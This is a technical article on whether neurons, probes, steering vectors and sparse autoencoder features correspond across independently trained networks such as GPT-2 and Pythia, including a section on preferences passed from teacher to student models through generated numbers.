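One explanation for why width helps treats neurons as random draws. In a very wide network, each neuron has so little influence on the output that it responds to the average behaviour of the layer rather than to any other single neuron. Training then acts on each neuron almost independently, and the trained neurons resemble a large sample from some distribution of weights. A second run draws another sample from the same distribution. The two samples contain no identical neurons, but as the networks get wider, each neuron in one has a closer match in the other.

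This is unlike Saad and Solla's two-neuron example, where the neurons competed directly for two jobs.

In a simple case, a single number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 describes each neuron in two networks. The best matching sorts each network's neurons by that number and pairs them in order. The average gap between matched neurons is then about 0.44/√n for n neurons, or 0.044 for 100 neurons and 0.0044 for 10,000. If each neuron takes d numbers to describe, with d at least 3, the gap shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many neurons, which is 8 times as many for d = 3 and 1,024 times for d = 10. For filters with 76 independent weights, like those in the first layer of Cretu and colleagues' network, halving the gap would take about 10²³ times as many neurons.

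Ferbach, Goujaud and colleagues (2023) made this argument rigorous in *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport*. They proved that two sufficiently wide networks with one hidden layer, both trained by stochastic gradient descent, very probably have almost no barrier after re-ordering. For deeper networks they assumed that the neurons' weights are independent, which training does not guarantee. Their bounds depend on the dimension of the set in which the weights lie, so the theory is relevant to networks of practical width only if training confines each neuron's weights to a set with far fewer dimensions than the neuron has weights.

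### A low barrier without twins

Two networks can average well after re-ordering even if some neurons in one have no match in the other. Suppose that in each network 500 hidden neurons each add 0.02 to the lead of the correct class, for a total of 10. After re-ordering, 300 pairs match exactly and 200 pairs are unrelated.

Averaging leaves the twins unchanged, so they still contribute 6. For an unrelated pair, the averaged neuron has half of each incoming weight vector and half of each outgoing weight. Leaving aside the nonlinear function, its contribution is

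¼(v_A h_A + v_B h_B + v_A h_B + v_B h_A),

where h is a neuron's activation and v its outgoing weight. The first two terms add up to 0.04, so the pair contributes 0.01, half of what it did before. The last two mix unrelated neurons and have random signs, so over 200 pairs they mostly cancel, leaving about ±0.1. The lead falls from 10 to roughly 8. The averaged network chooses the same class with almost the same loss, although 40% of the neurons have no twin.

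The example has only one hidden layer, but in a deep network the losses accumulate because each layer receives weaker and noisier inputs from the one below. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) found this in *REPAIR*, where the hidden activations of re-ordered and averaged networks varied much less than those of the originals. Rescaling the activations, without changing which neurons were paired, reduced the barrier by 90% for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and by 74% for a 50-layer one on ImageNet. Much of the apparent failure to match neurons was therefore a loss of scale, which imperfect matches cause and rescaling mostly repairs.

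Re-ordering neurons is not enough to align transformers, because their residual streams can also differ by a rotation. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* allowed both and found paths with a low or zero barrier between independently trained image transformers and between GPT-2 language models. Comparisons of individual neurons in GPT-2 suggest much less similarity between models.

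### Neurons that recur in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues compared neuron activations on 100 million tokens of text across GPT-2 models trained from five different seeds. About 4% of the neurons in GPT-2 Small and a little over 1% in GPT-2 Medium were universal, with an average excess correlation above 0.5.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* followed five GPT-2 Small models through training, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the full run, with 5 million tokens. It counted the universal neurons separately for each pair of models, which is an easier test to pass than an average over several:

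| Training steps | Universal at a threshold of 0.6 | At 0.5 | At 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.00% | 4.74% | 9.58% |
| 200,000 | 2.35% | 5.56% | 10.99% |
| 300,000 | 2.41% | 5.71% | 11.33% |

Moving the threshold by 0.1 in either direction roughly doubles or halves the share, so there is no natural boundary between universal neurons and the rest, and the figure of about 5% depends as much on the threshold as on the models.

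By the first checkpoint, the share of neurons that were universal at the standard threshold had already reached 83% of its value at the last checkpoint. Most of these neurons must have emerged during the first quarter of training, which the study did not examine. More than 80% of universal neurons still qualified at the next checkpoint, and more than 90% did in the last two of the twelve layers. Turnover was highest in the lower middle layers.

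The study also tested whether universal neurons matter by setting their outputs to zero. This changed the model's predictions substantially, most of all in the first layer, while removing non-universal neurons changed them little. According to the description, the second test removed all the non-universal neurons, which would be about 94% of the feed-forward neurons, and it is hard to believe that this would barely affect a language model's predictions. If the test instead removed a control group about as large as the universal group, the result is plausible. It would then mean that universal neurons affect predictions more than a similar number of other neurons do, but not that the others are dispensable.

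GPT-2 models can have a low barrier between them even if only around 5% of their neurons are universal, for the reasons in the averaging example. The threshold for universality is also strict. A neuron whose best partner correlates with it at 0.6 is not universal if the best rotated axis reaches 0.2, but it may still average reasonably well with that partner.

### Larger models

Dravid and colleagues counted mutual best matches between models from different families, such as Pythia and OPT, with up to 30 billion parameters. The number of matched neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7. The total number of neurons rose about fifty-fold from the smallest models to the largest, from 40,000 to 2 million. With an exponent of 0.6, matches would rise only about tenfold, so the matched share would fall to about a fifth of its starting value.

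These models differ in training data and design as well as seeds, so the counts don't isolate the effect of randomness. The trend is still informative, since it also appeared in vision models and among neurons that matched across three language-model families.

To explain it, Dravid and colleagues assume that a network has more features to represent than neurons, and that the r-th most important feature has importance proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1. Giving a feature a neuron largely to itself reduces interference from other features, but with diminishing returns. The total amount of isolation the network can provide is proportional to its number of neurons, N. The best allocation isolates the most important features and leaves the rest in mixtures, and the number of isolated features grows as N^(1/β). If β is 2, doubling the neurons adds only 41% more isolated features.

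When the same feature dominates a neuron in both models, those two neurons are easy to match. Other neurons respond to a mixture of features, and the mixtures differ from model to model, so these neurons have no close match even if every feature in the mixture exists in both models.

The model also predicts that matched neurons should become more selective as networks grow, and measurements support this. In Pythia, the outgoing weights of matched neurons pointed to fewer words as the networks grew, while those of other neurons showed no such trend. One matched neuron distinguished JavaScript from other programming languages almost perfectly, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.98. An unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09. This comparison of two hand-picked neurons illustrates the difference but doesn't measure how common it is.

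The falling share need not contradict the theory that wider networks match better, because that theory holds the task fixed and adds neurons until they crowd together. Even then, two growing samples from one fixed distribution should keep a roughly constant share of mutual best matches. A larger language model also learns more features, particularly rarer ones from specialised text such as code and mathematics, so its added neurons represent new features instead of crowding around the old ones.

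Another possibility is that the measure itself changes with size. Shi and colleagues demonstrated this for centered kernel alignment. Its average score for randomly paired inputs is

√(D_A · D_B)/(m − 1),

where m is the number of inputs and D is each layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions over which its activity spreads. With 1,024 inputs, the chance score is 0.05 if both dimensions are 50 and 0.20 if both are 200. When they corrected the highest score over all layers for chance, the upward trend with model size vanished in the BLOOMZ family (from 0.89 to −0.02) but survived in Pythia (from 0.93 to 0.89), where the raw score grew faster than the chance level. At fixed layers, the corrected trend kept its direction in every family they tested.

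The rotated baseline for universal neurons could also rise or fall with model size. If a layer's activity spreads evenly over D directions, a neuron with a signal inside that space typically correlates at about 1/√D with a random axis. The best of 36,864 axes, one for each neuron in GPT-2 Small, would reach about 4.2/√D, and the best of the 98,304 in GPT-2 Medium about 4.4/√D. The baseline therefore depends much more on the effective dimension, D, than on the number of neurons. At D = 100, the baseline in GPT-2 Small would be 0.42, and a neuron would need a partner with a correlation of 0.92 to count as universal. At D = 1,000, the baseline would be 0.13, and a correlation of 0.63 would be enough.

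If larger models spread their activity over more directions, the rotated baseline falls, but the chance level of centered kernel alignment rises. Comparing the share of universal neurons in GPT-2 Small and Medium therefore requires knowing each model's baseline. The declining share that Dravid and colleagues found does not depend on the rotated baseline, because they counted mutual best matches without subtracting it.

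## Carrying an interpretation from one network to another

An interpretation of a network's internals can be a label on a neuron, a probe (a small classifier that predicts some property from a layer's activations), a dictionary of features from a sparse autoencoder, or a claim about a whole subspace. Neuron labels are the hardest to transfer. When the starting weights change, a labelled neuron's counterpart has a different index, and most neurons in GPT-2 have no close counterpart. The other kinds of interpretation draw on many neurons at once, so they can transfer without exact neuron matches, but only after someone has aligned the two networks.

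### Moving a classifier between networks

To measure how much scrambled neuron positions reduce a classifier's performance, Cretu and colleagues trained one to predict a yes-or-no fact about each image from the 500 activations in the second-to-last layer of their small CIFAR-10 network. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" image above a random "no" image, so 0.5 is chance.

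A classifier trained on the target network itself scored 0.805. A classifier trained on ten other networks scored 0.750 on the target if those networks had the target's starting weights and 0.509 if they did not. Re-ordering the ten networks' neurons to match the target raised the 0.509 to 0.813. Ten networks supply more training data than one, so the higher score doesn't mean that re-ordered copies are better than the original.

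The toy network from the first section shows how the failure happens. A probe with weights 2, −1 and 0 on the activations 1, 2 and 0 gives 0. If neurons 1 and 2 swap places, the same probe gives 3, although the network's output is unchanged. Swapping the probe's first two weights makes the result 0 again.

VGG-16, a much deeper network, showed the same pattern. The classifier scored 0.686 when trained on the target, 0.670 with shared starting weights, 0.525 with different ones and 0.672 after re-ordering. One layer further down, the scores were 0.682, 0.651, 0.501 and 0.673.

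These are the scores for the best re-ordering method, and the choice of method mattered a great deal. The table sets the small network's AUC beside two measures from the earlier re-ordering experiments:

| Networks used to train the classifier | Correlation of same-index neurons, third layer | Weight distance, output layer | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| New start, no re-ordering | 0.01 | 12.87 | 0.509 |
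| Sorted by summed weights | 0.01 | 12.74 | 0.511 |
| Matched by weights, bottom-up | 0.12 | 11.01 | 0.581 |
| Matched by activation correlation | 0.20 | 11.49 | 0.639 |
| Matched by activation distance | 0.20 | 10.54 | 0.652 |
| Re-ordered before training | – | 8.56 | 0.757 |
| Matched by weights, top-down | 0.08 | 5.71 | 0.813 |
| Shared start, no re-ordering | 0.18 | 7.55 | 0.750 |

Top-down matching produced less similar neurons than activation matching did, but it fully restored the classifier's performance. The AUC follows the output layer's distance much more closely than it follows the neurons' correlation. Top-down matching pairs neurons by their outgoing weights, and so by the classes they support, which apparently mattered more for this classifier than which images activate a neuron. The comparison is rough, since the networks behind the AUCs trained on slightly more images than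 those behind the other two columns, but it suggests that the best pairing of two networks' neurons depends on what the pairing is used for. In VGG-16, matching by activation distance did as well as top-down matching, while bottom-up matching scored only 0.530, so testing bottom-up matching alone would have suggested that the classifier could not be moved at all.

Summaries that ignore neuron order avoid the problem. When Cretu and colleagues gave the classifier the gradients of the same layer's weights instead of its activations, it scored 0.806 across networks with no re-ordering, against 0.810 on the target. They think it relied on the gradients' overall size, which is the same in any order. They also built a classifier that treats the neurons as an unordered set and pools their activations and gradients. On CIFAR-10, this did no better than leaving the neurons scrambled. In a network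 for tabular records, it worked about as well as re-ordering, possibly because the layer has 128 neurons instead of 500 and pooling over fewer neurons loses less information about each one.

### Carrying a probe through a linear map

Re-ordering is a strict way to line up two layers. A looser one is to run the same inputs through both networks and fit a linear map from network A's activations a to network B's activations b. If b ≈ Ma + c, then a probe that reads w·b in network B becomes

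(Mᵀw)·a + w·c

in network A. The map needs no labelled examples, which is an advantage over training a new probe, but the new probe may draw on every neuron in the layer even if the old one used only three.

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, tested how much such a map preserves. They passed the output of one image network's lower layers through a single map of this kind into the upper layers of another network, which had the same architecture but different starting weights. The map could mix the filters freely, whereas Godfrey and colleagues allowed only re-ordering and scaling in a similar experiment.

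Training the map to make the joined network imitate the second network's outputs gave nearly full accuracy in ResNet-20. Even at the worst joint, after the first convolutional layer, the joined network kept 80% of the second network's accuracy. Fitting the map directly to the activations by least squares worked at many layers, but accuracy collapsed at several others.

The gap between the two methods is a reason to be cautious about probes. A least-squares map mainly fits the directions in which activations vary most, but later layers may depend on a signal that varies little. A map that explains 95% of a layer's variance may completely lose a property that accounts for 2% of it.

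The trained map doesn't have this weakness, but its success proves less. Csiszárik and colleagues also joined a network trained on ImageNet to one trained on celebrity faces, and the loss of accuracy was sometimes surprisingly small. A trained map can evidently build usable inputs for the upper layers from features learned for another task. So the information in a whole layer does tend to survive a change of seed, in a form that a linear map can recover from the other network's layer. This doesn't show that the two networks divide that information into the same features.

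### One autoencoder, two Pythia models

Sparse autoencoders are meant to find those features. The encoder turns an activation vector h into a long list of feature strengths, z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), most of which are zero. The decoder rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of directions, one per feature, plus a bias, ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec. A researcher can label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, and would like to reuse those labels for a new model.

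*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (May 2026) tested whether an autoencoder trained on one network's residual stream works on another's, using nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds. Pythia-70m is a small language model whose residual stream has 512 coordinates. An autoencoder trained on one copy failed on the others. Its explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the mean, averaged between −2.11 and 0.75 depending on the layer, and it was negative from the third layer on. A negative score means that the reconstruction is worse than guessing the mean. For example, a reconstruction that varies as much as the data but is unrelated to them has twice the error of guessing the mean, which gives a score of −1.

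Rotating the second model's activations to align with the first's corrected most of the mismatch. If A₁ and A₂ hold the two models' activations on the same text, the best rotation is R = UVᵀ, where A₂ᵀA₁ = USVᵀ is a singular value decomposition. After this rotation, the first model's autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance in the second model's activations.

The paper concludes that independently trained transformers have the same features up to a random rotation, but its controls support a weaker claim. In a much smaller model trained to check sequences of brackets, the autoencoder also reconstructed random noise, provided the noise had the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The noise scored 0.94 to 0.98, and another model's rotated activations scored 0.976 to 0.990. Noise has no features, so a high score mainly shows that the rotation has aligned the directions in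 which the two models' activations vary most.

A better test checks whether the same feature responds to the same text in both models. Before the rotation, a feature's strengths in two Pythia models had an average correlation of 0.01 to 0.08, depending on the layer. After the rotation, the average was 0.25 to 0.44, and between 15% and 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5. The rotation clearly recovers some of the correspondence between the two models' features, but in most layers the majority of labels would be unreliable in the second model.

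One result in the paper is hard to reconcile with the rest. When each Pythia model got its own autoencoder, the decoder directions of the different autoencoders matched closely without any rotation, with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. If the models' axes differ by a random rotation, the same feature should point in unrelated directions in the two models, and the best cosine among some 4,000 random directions in 512 dimensions would be only about 0.16. Shared starting weights in the autoencoders would explain the high figure if training hardly moved the decoders, which is conceivable because the autoencoders were trained and tested on a total of 65,536 tokens, about 16 per feature. In that case, the cosine would not measure similarity between the models.

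The evidence that the rotation is random also needs care. The paper measures how far R is from leaving every coordinate in place, and

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr R,

where d is the number of coordinates and tr R is the sum of R's diagonal entries. For a random rotation the trace is about 0 and the distance is √1024, or 32.00. The measured average was 31.99. But a random re-ordering leaves one coordinate in place on average, so its trace is 1 and its distance is 31.97, and this measure can hardly tell the two apart. What does rule out a mere re-ordering is the distance from R to the nearest permutation, which would then be 0 and was in fact 29.6. By a rough calculation, a purely random rotation would come no closer than 29.8 on average. The small difference may be a trace of the original axes, in keeping with de Varda and colleagues' finding that the axes matter a little.

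Researchers may also want to carry over steering vectors, which are directions added to the residual stream to push a model towards, say, positive sentiment. Three vectors from one Pythia model, added unrotated to the others, changed their outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original's. The change was measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which captures how much the predictions changed but not whether they moved in the intended direction. The experiment shows that an unrotated vector has unpredictable effects in a new model, but it doesn't establish that a rotated one works.

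### Two autoencoders, one model

All comparisons of this kind involve two sets of random choices, because the autoencoder also starts from random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the language model and the text fixed and changed only the autoencoder's seed. When they trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one feed-forward network of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared under both seeds. The model's neurons were identical in both runs, so differences in the model cannot explain why the other 70% did not match.

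Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break up a model's activations, not a list of the features the model really uses. They also found that autoencoders with ReLU and a penalty on total feature strength were more stable than TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k strongest features for each input.

The training objective also affects whether autoencoders trained from different seeds learn similar features. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared autoencoders trained to reconstruct a layer's activations with autoencoders trained only to preserve the model's final output. The first kind found similar features across seeds, but the second did not, presumably because many different dictionaries can lead to the same output. The second kind became stable across seeds when it also had to reproduce the activations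 of later layers.

Size makes a large difference. In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, published figures for a single model, Google's gemini-embedding-2, which turns a text into a vector of 3,072 numbers. They counted two features as the same if their decoder directions had a cosine of at least 0.7:

| Features in the dictionary | Matched under another seed | Share |
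|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The share falls, but the number of matched features keeps rising. Between the last two rows, the dictionary gained 28,672 features and 14,292 matches, so about half of the added features were reproducible. Such matches can't arise by chance, because the closest of 32,768 random directions in this space would have a cosine below 0.1. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained a 15-feature autoencoder with five seeds and found that an average of 14 features (93.3%) matched.

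Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about their results than Paulo and Belrose are about theirs. They assume that a model builds each representation from a fixed set of "atomic" features, only a few of which are active at once. Under that assumption, they prove that a dictionary with a suitable sparsity setting recovers the most common atoms, and that a larger dictionary recovers more of them. The unstable features would then be the rare ones that the dictionary barely has room for. Some of their other results fit this explanation. About 70% of the features in their 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary, and in the larger dictionaries common features were more likely to persist than rare ones.

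Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. For principal components, the directions of greatest variance, the overlap was mostly 0% and never above 15%.

The two readings differ on what the unmatched features are, and matching rates alone can't show which is right. A feature may be missing from the second dictionary because it was never real, because it was too rare, or because the second dictionary divides the same region of activation space differently.

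In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on the same layer of GPT-2. They took one as a reference and counted how many of the other 95 contained each of its features. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of them, but the distribution was uneven: many features appeared in nearly every autoencoder, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few in between.

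Gerasimov and colleagues found that deleting stable features, which kept reappearing, damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than deleting four times as many unstable features, which almost never reappeared. Stable features are active about 2.4 times as often, but deleting four times as many unstable ones more than compensated for this. Unstable features tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words.

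The unstable features did not recur individually across seeds, but the subspace they span did. Directions learned under one seed captured the unstable features of another seed almost as well as that seed's own directions. This is the same ambiguity as in the earlier examples, where two networks share a subspace but use different axes.

However, this result should be compared with a random baseline. The unstable features have an effective dimension of 59% to 65% of the layer's width, and a random subspace of that size would capture around 60% of any direction's squared length. Another test is more convincing. A simple classifier trained to tell unstable decoder directions from the rest under one seed did almost as well under another, so these features do occupy a recognisable region.

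When researchers compare dictionaries across models, both seeds affect the result. The largest Gemini dictionary and one of the same size for a different embedding model, Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, had 11,000 pairs of features whose activations correlated above 0.7, or about 8% of the 131,072 features in each. Two dictionaries of this size for the same model would probably also disagree on a large share of features, so differences between the models probably don't account for all of the remaining 92%.

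*PhysSAE* (2026) separated the two sources by training three autoencoders on each network in a set that solves physics equations. Features from different autoencoder seeds matched poorly, with an average cosine of about 0.35. But a measure of how localised causal effects are inside the network was stable across network seeds. A broad claim of this kind can therefore hold even when the features used to reach it don't recur.

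### Models with a common start

Interpretations should carry over most easily between models fine-tuned from the same base, because those models start from the same trained weights. In Cretu and colleagues' experiment, even a shared random initialisation raised the classifier's score from chance to 0.750.

For language models, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* cites a 2024 result by Kissane and colleagues that autoencoders trained on a base model's residual stream usually carry over to its chat version with light fine-tuning. Kwok and colleagues' experiments with BERT are consistent with this, since weight matching between its fine-tuned copies left every neuron in place.

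A shared starting point does not guarantee that an interpretation will carry over if much training follows. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* also compared two checkpoints of a single Pythia-70m run, from steps 3,000 and 143,000. An autoencoder for the early checkpoint had an explained variance of 0.907 on that checkpoint and −0.86 at the end of training. A rotation raised the second figure only to 0.73.

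The autoencoder failed even though the axes had stayed roughly in place. By the formula above, the measured distance of 16.81 means that R's diagonal entries averaged 0.72, where 1 would mean no rotation and models from different seeds average about 0. Step 3,000 is only 2% of the way through the run, so this is a far harsher test than ordinary fine-tuning. In the small bracket model, an autoencoder moved from step 30,000 to step 58,000 still explained 0.90 to 0.95 without any rotation.

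High average scores can also hide the change that matters most. Fine-tuning targets particular behaviour, such as refusing certain requests, and the text on which that behaviour appears may be a tiny part of the test set. A base model's dictionary might reconstruct almost all of the chat model's activations yet have no feature for the new behaviour. A probe can likewise score well on average and fail on the inputs that the fine-tuning was meant to affect, so it is best checked on those inputs.

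### Preferences that pass through numbers

A shared start can also influence what one model picks up from another's output. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model that researchers have fine-tuned to prefer some animal writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" that trains on those numbers comes to prefer the same animal. Cloud and colleagues had explained this by a shared initialisation. Suppose fine-tuning moved the teacher's weights by Δ, and J is the matrix that turns a small change of weights into a change of outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A gradient step towards them moves the student by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate, and the overlap of this step with the teacher's own change is

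Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any data at all therefore pulls the student the teacher's way. If the two models start from different weights, they have different matrices J and the argument no longer holds.

Tang and colleagues tested whether the shared start is necessary. They used the 160-million-parameter Pythia models, including the two they had trained from new starting weights, and billion-parameter OLMo models. They trained students under many settings and counted how many ended with a stronger preference than every control student, whose teacher had no such preference:

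| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same start, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different start, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
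| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |

In Pythia, sharing the starting weights clearly helped, but sharing the data order did not. In OLMo, sharing the starting weights made no visible difference, and sharing the training text seemed to help a little. Preferences passed more often than chance would explain in every row, and also between Pythia and OLMo, so shared starting weights are not necessary in either family. The ranking of the percentages within a family is more informative than their exact values, which depend on the mix of training settings and on the highest control score, which varies by chance.

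The transfer of a preference between unrelated models does not show that their neurons correspond. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Much of the signal therefore lies in how often each number appears, which a student can learn from the data whatever the order of its neurons.

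When students learned from the teacher's full next-word probabilities instead of the numbers it generated, preferences also passed between different models, and students that shared the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage. A shared starting point seems to matter less when the outputs carry more information.

### What a comparison has to report

A cross-model comparison is hard to interpret unless readers know which random choices differed. For a language model with an autoencoder, these are the model's starting weights, its data and data order, and the autoencoder's seed. File names alone are not enough to identify these choices, because some PolyPythias models were mislabelled.

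A claim that an interpretation carries over from one network to another has to state which transformations the alignment allowed. A match found with neurons in their original positions is a stronger result than one found after re-ordering them, which is stronger than one that needs a rotation or an arbitrary linear map. Shi and colleagues argue that recent studies of shared representations contradict each other largely because they apply criteria of different strength to the same models. Whatever the criterion, the inputs used to fit the alignment should be separate from those used to score it.

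Similarity scores need a floor and a ceiling to be interpretable. The floor might come from randomly paired inputs, from rotated axes or, for autoencoders, from noise with the right covariance. The ceiling is often much lower than 1. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia-70m model with different seeds had an average same-layer similarity of only 0.376. If a comparison between two models scored 0.30 on that scale and unrelated features scored 0.10, the models would share (0.30 − 0.10)/(0.376 − 0.10), or 72%, of what the method can detect. With a ceiling of 1, the same score would give 22%.

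An average stability score is not enough to judge individual features, because most of the features Gerasimov and colleagues studied either recurred consistently or did not recur. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error. Five retrained dictionaries, rather than 96, are enough to pick out the features that deserve a lasting label, because a feature with an even chance of reappearing would turn up in all five only 3% of the time. A plausible description is no substitute for this test. Gerasimov and colleagues point out that automatic labelling also produces plausible descriptions for autoencoders trained on untrained transformers with random weights.

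Two features can point in the same direction and still affect the model differently when removed. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore proposes an output test, which checks whether an edit, such as deleting a feature, has similar effects for both features in a matched pair. It recommends reporting how many pairs pass this test alongside how many have a high cosine similarity. In DINOv2, an image model, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11, so a pass rate measured at one layer can't be assumed to hold at other layers.
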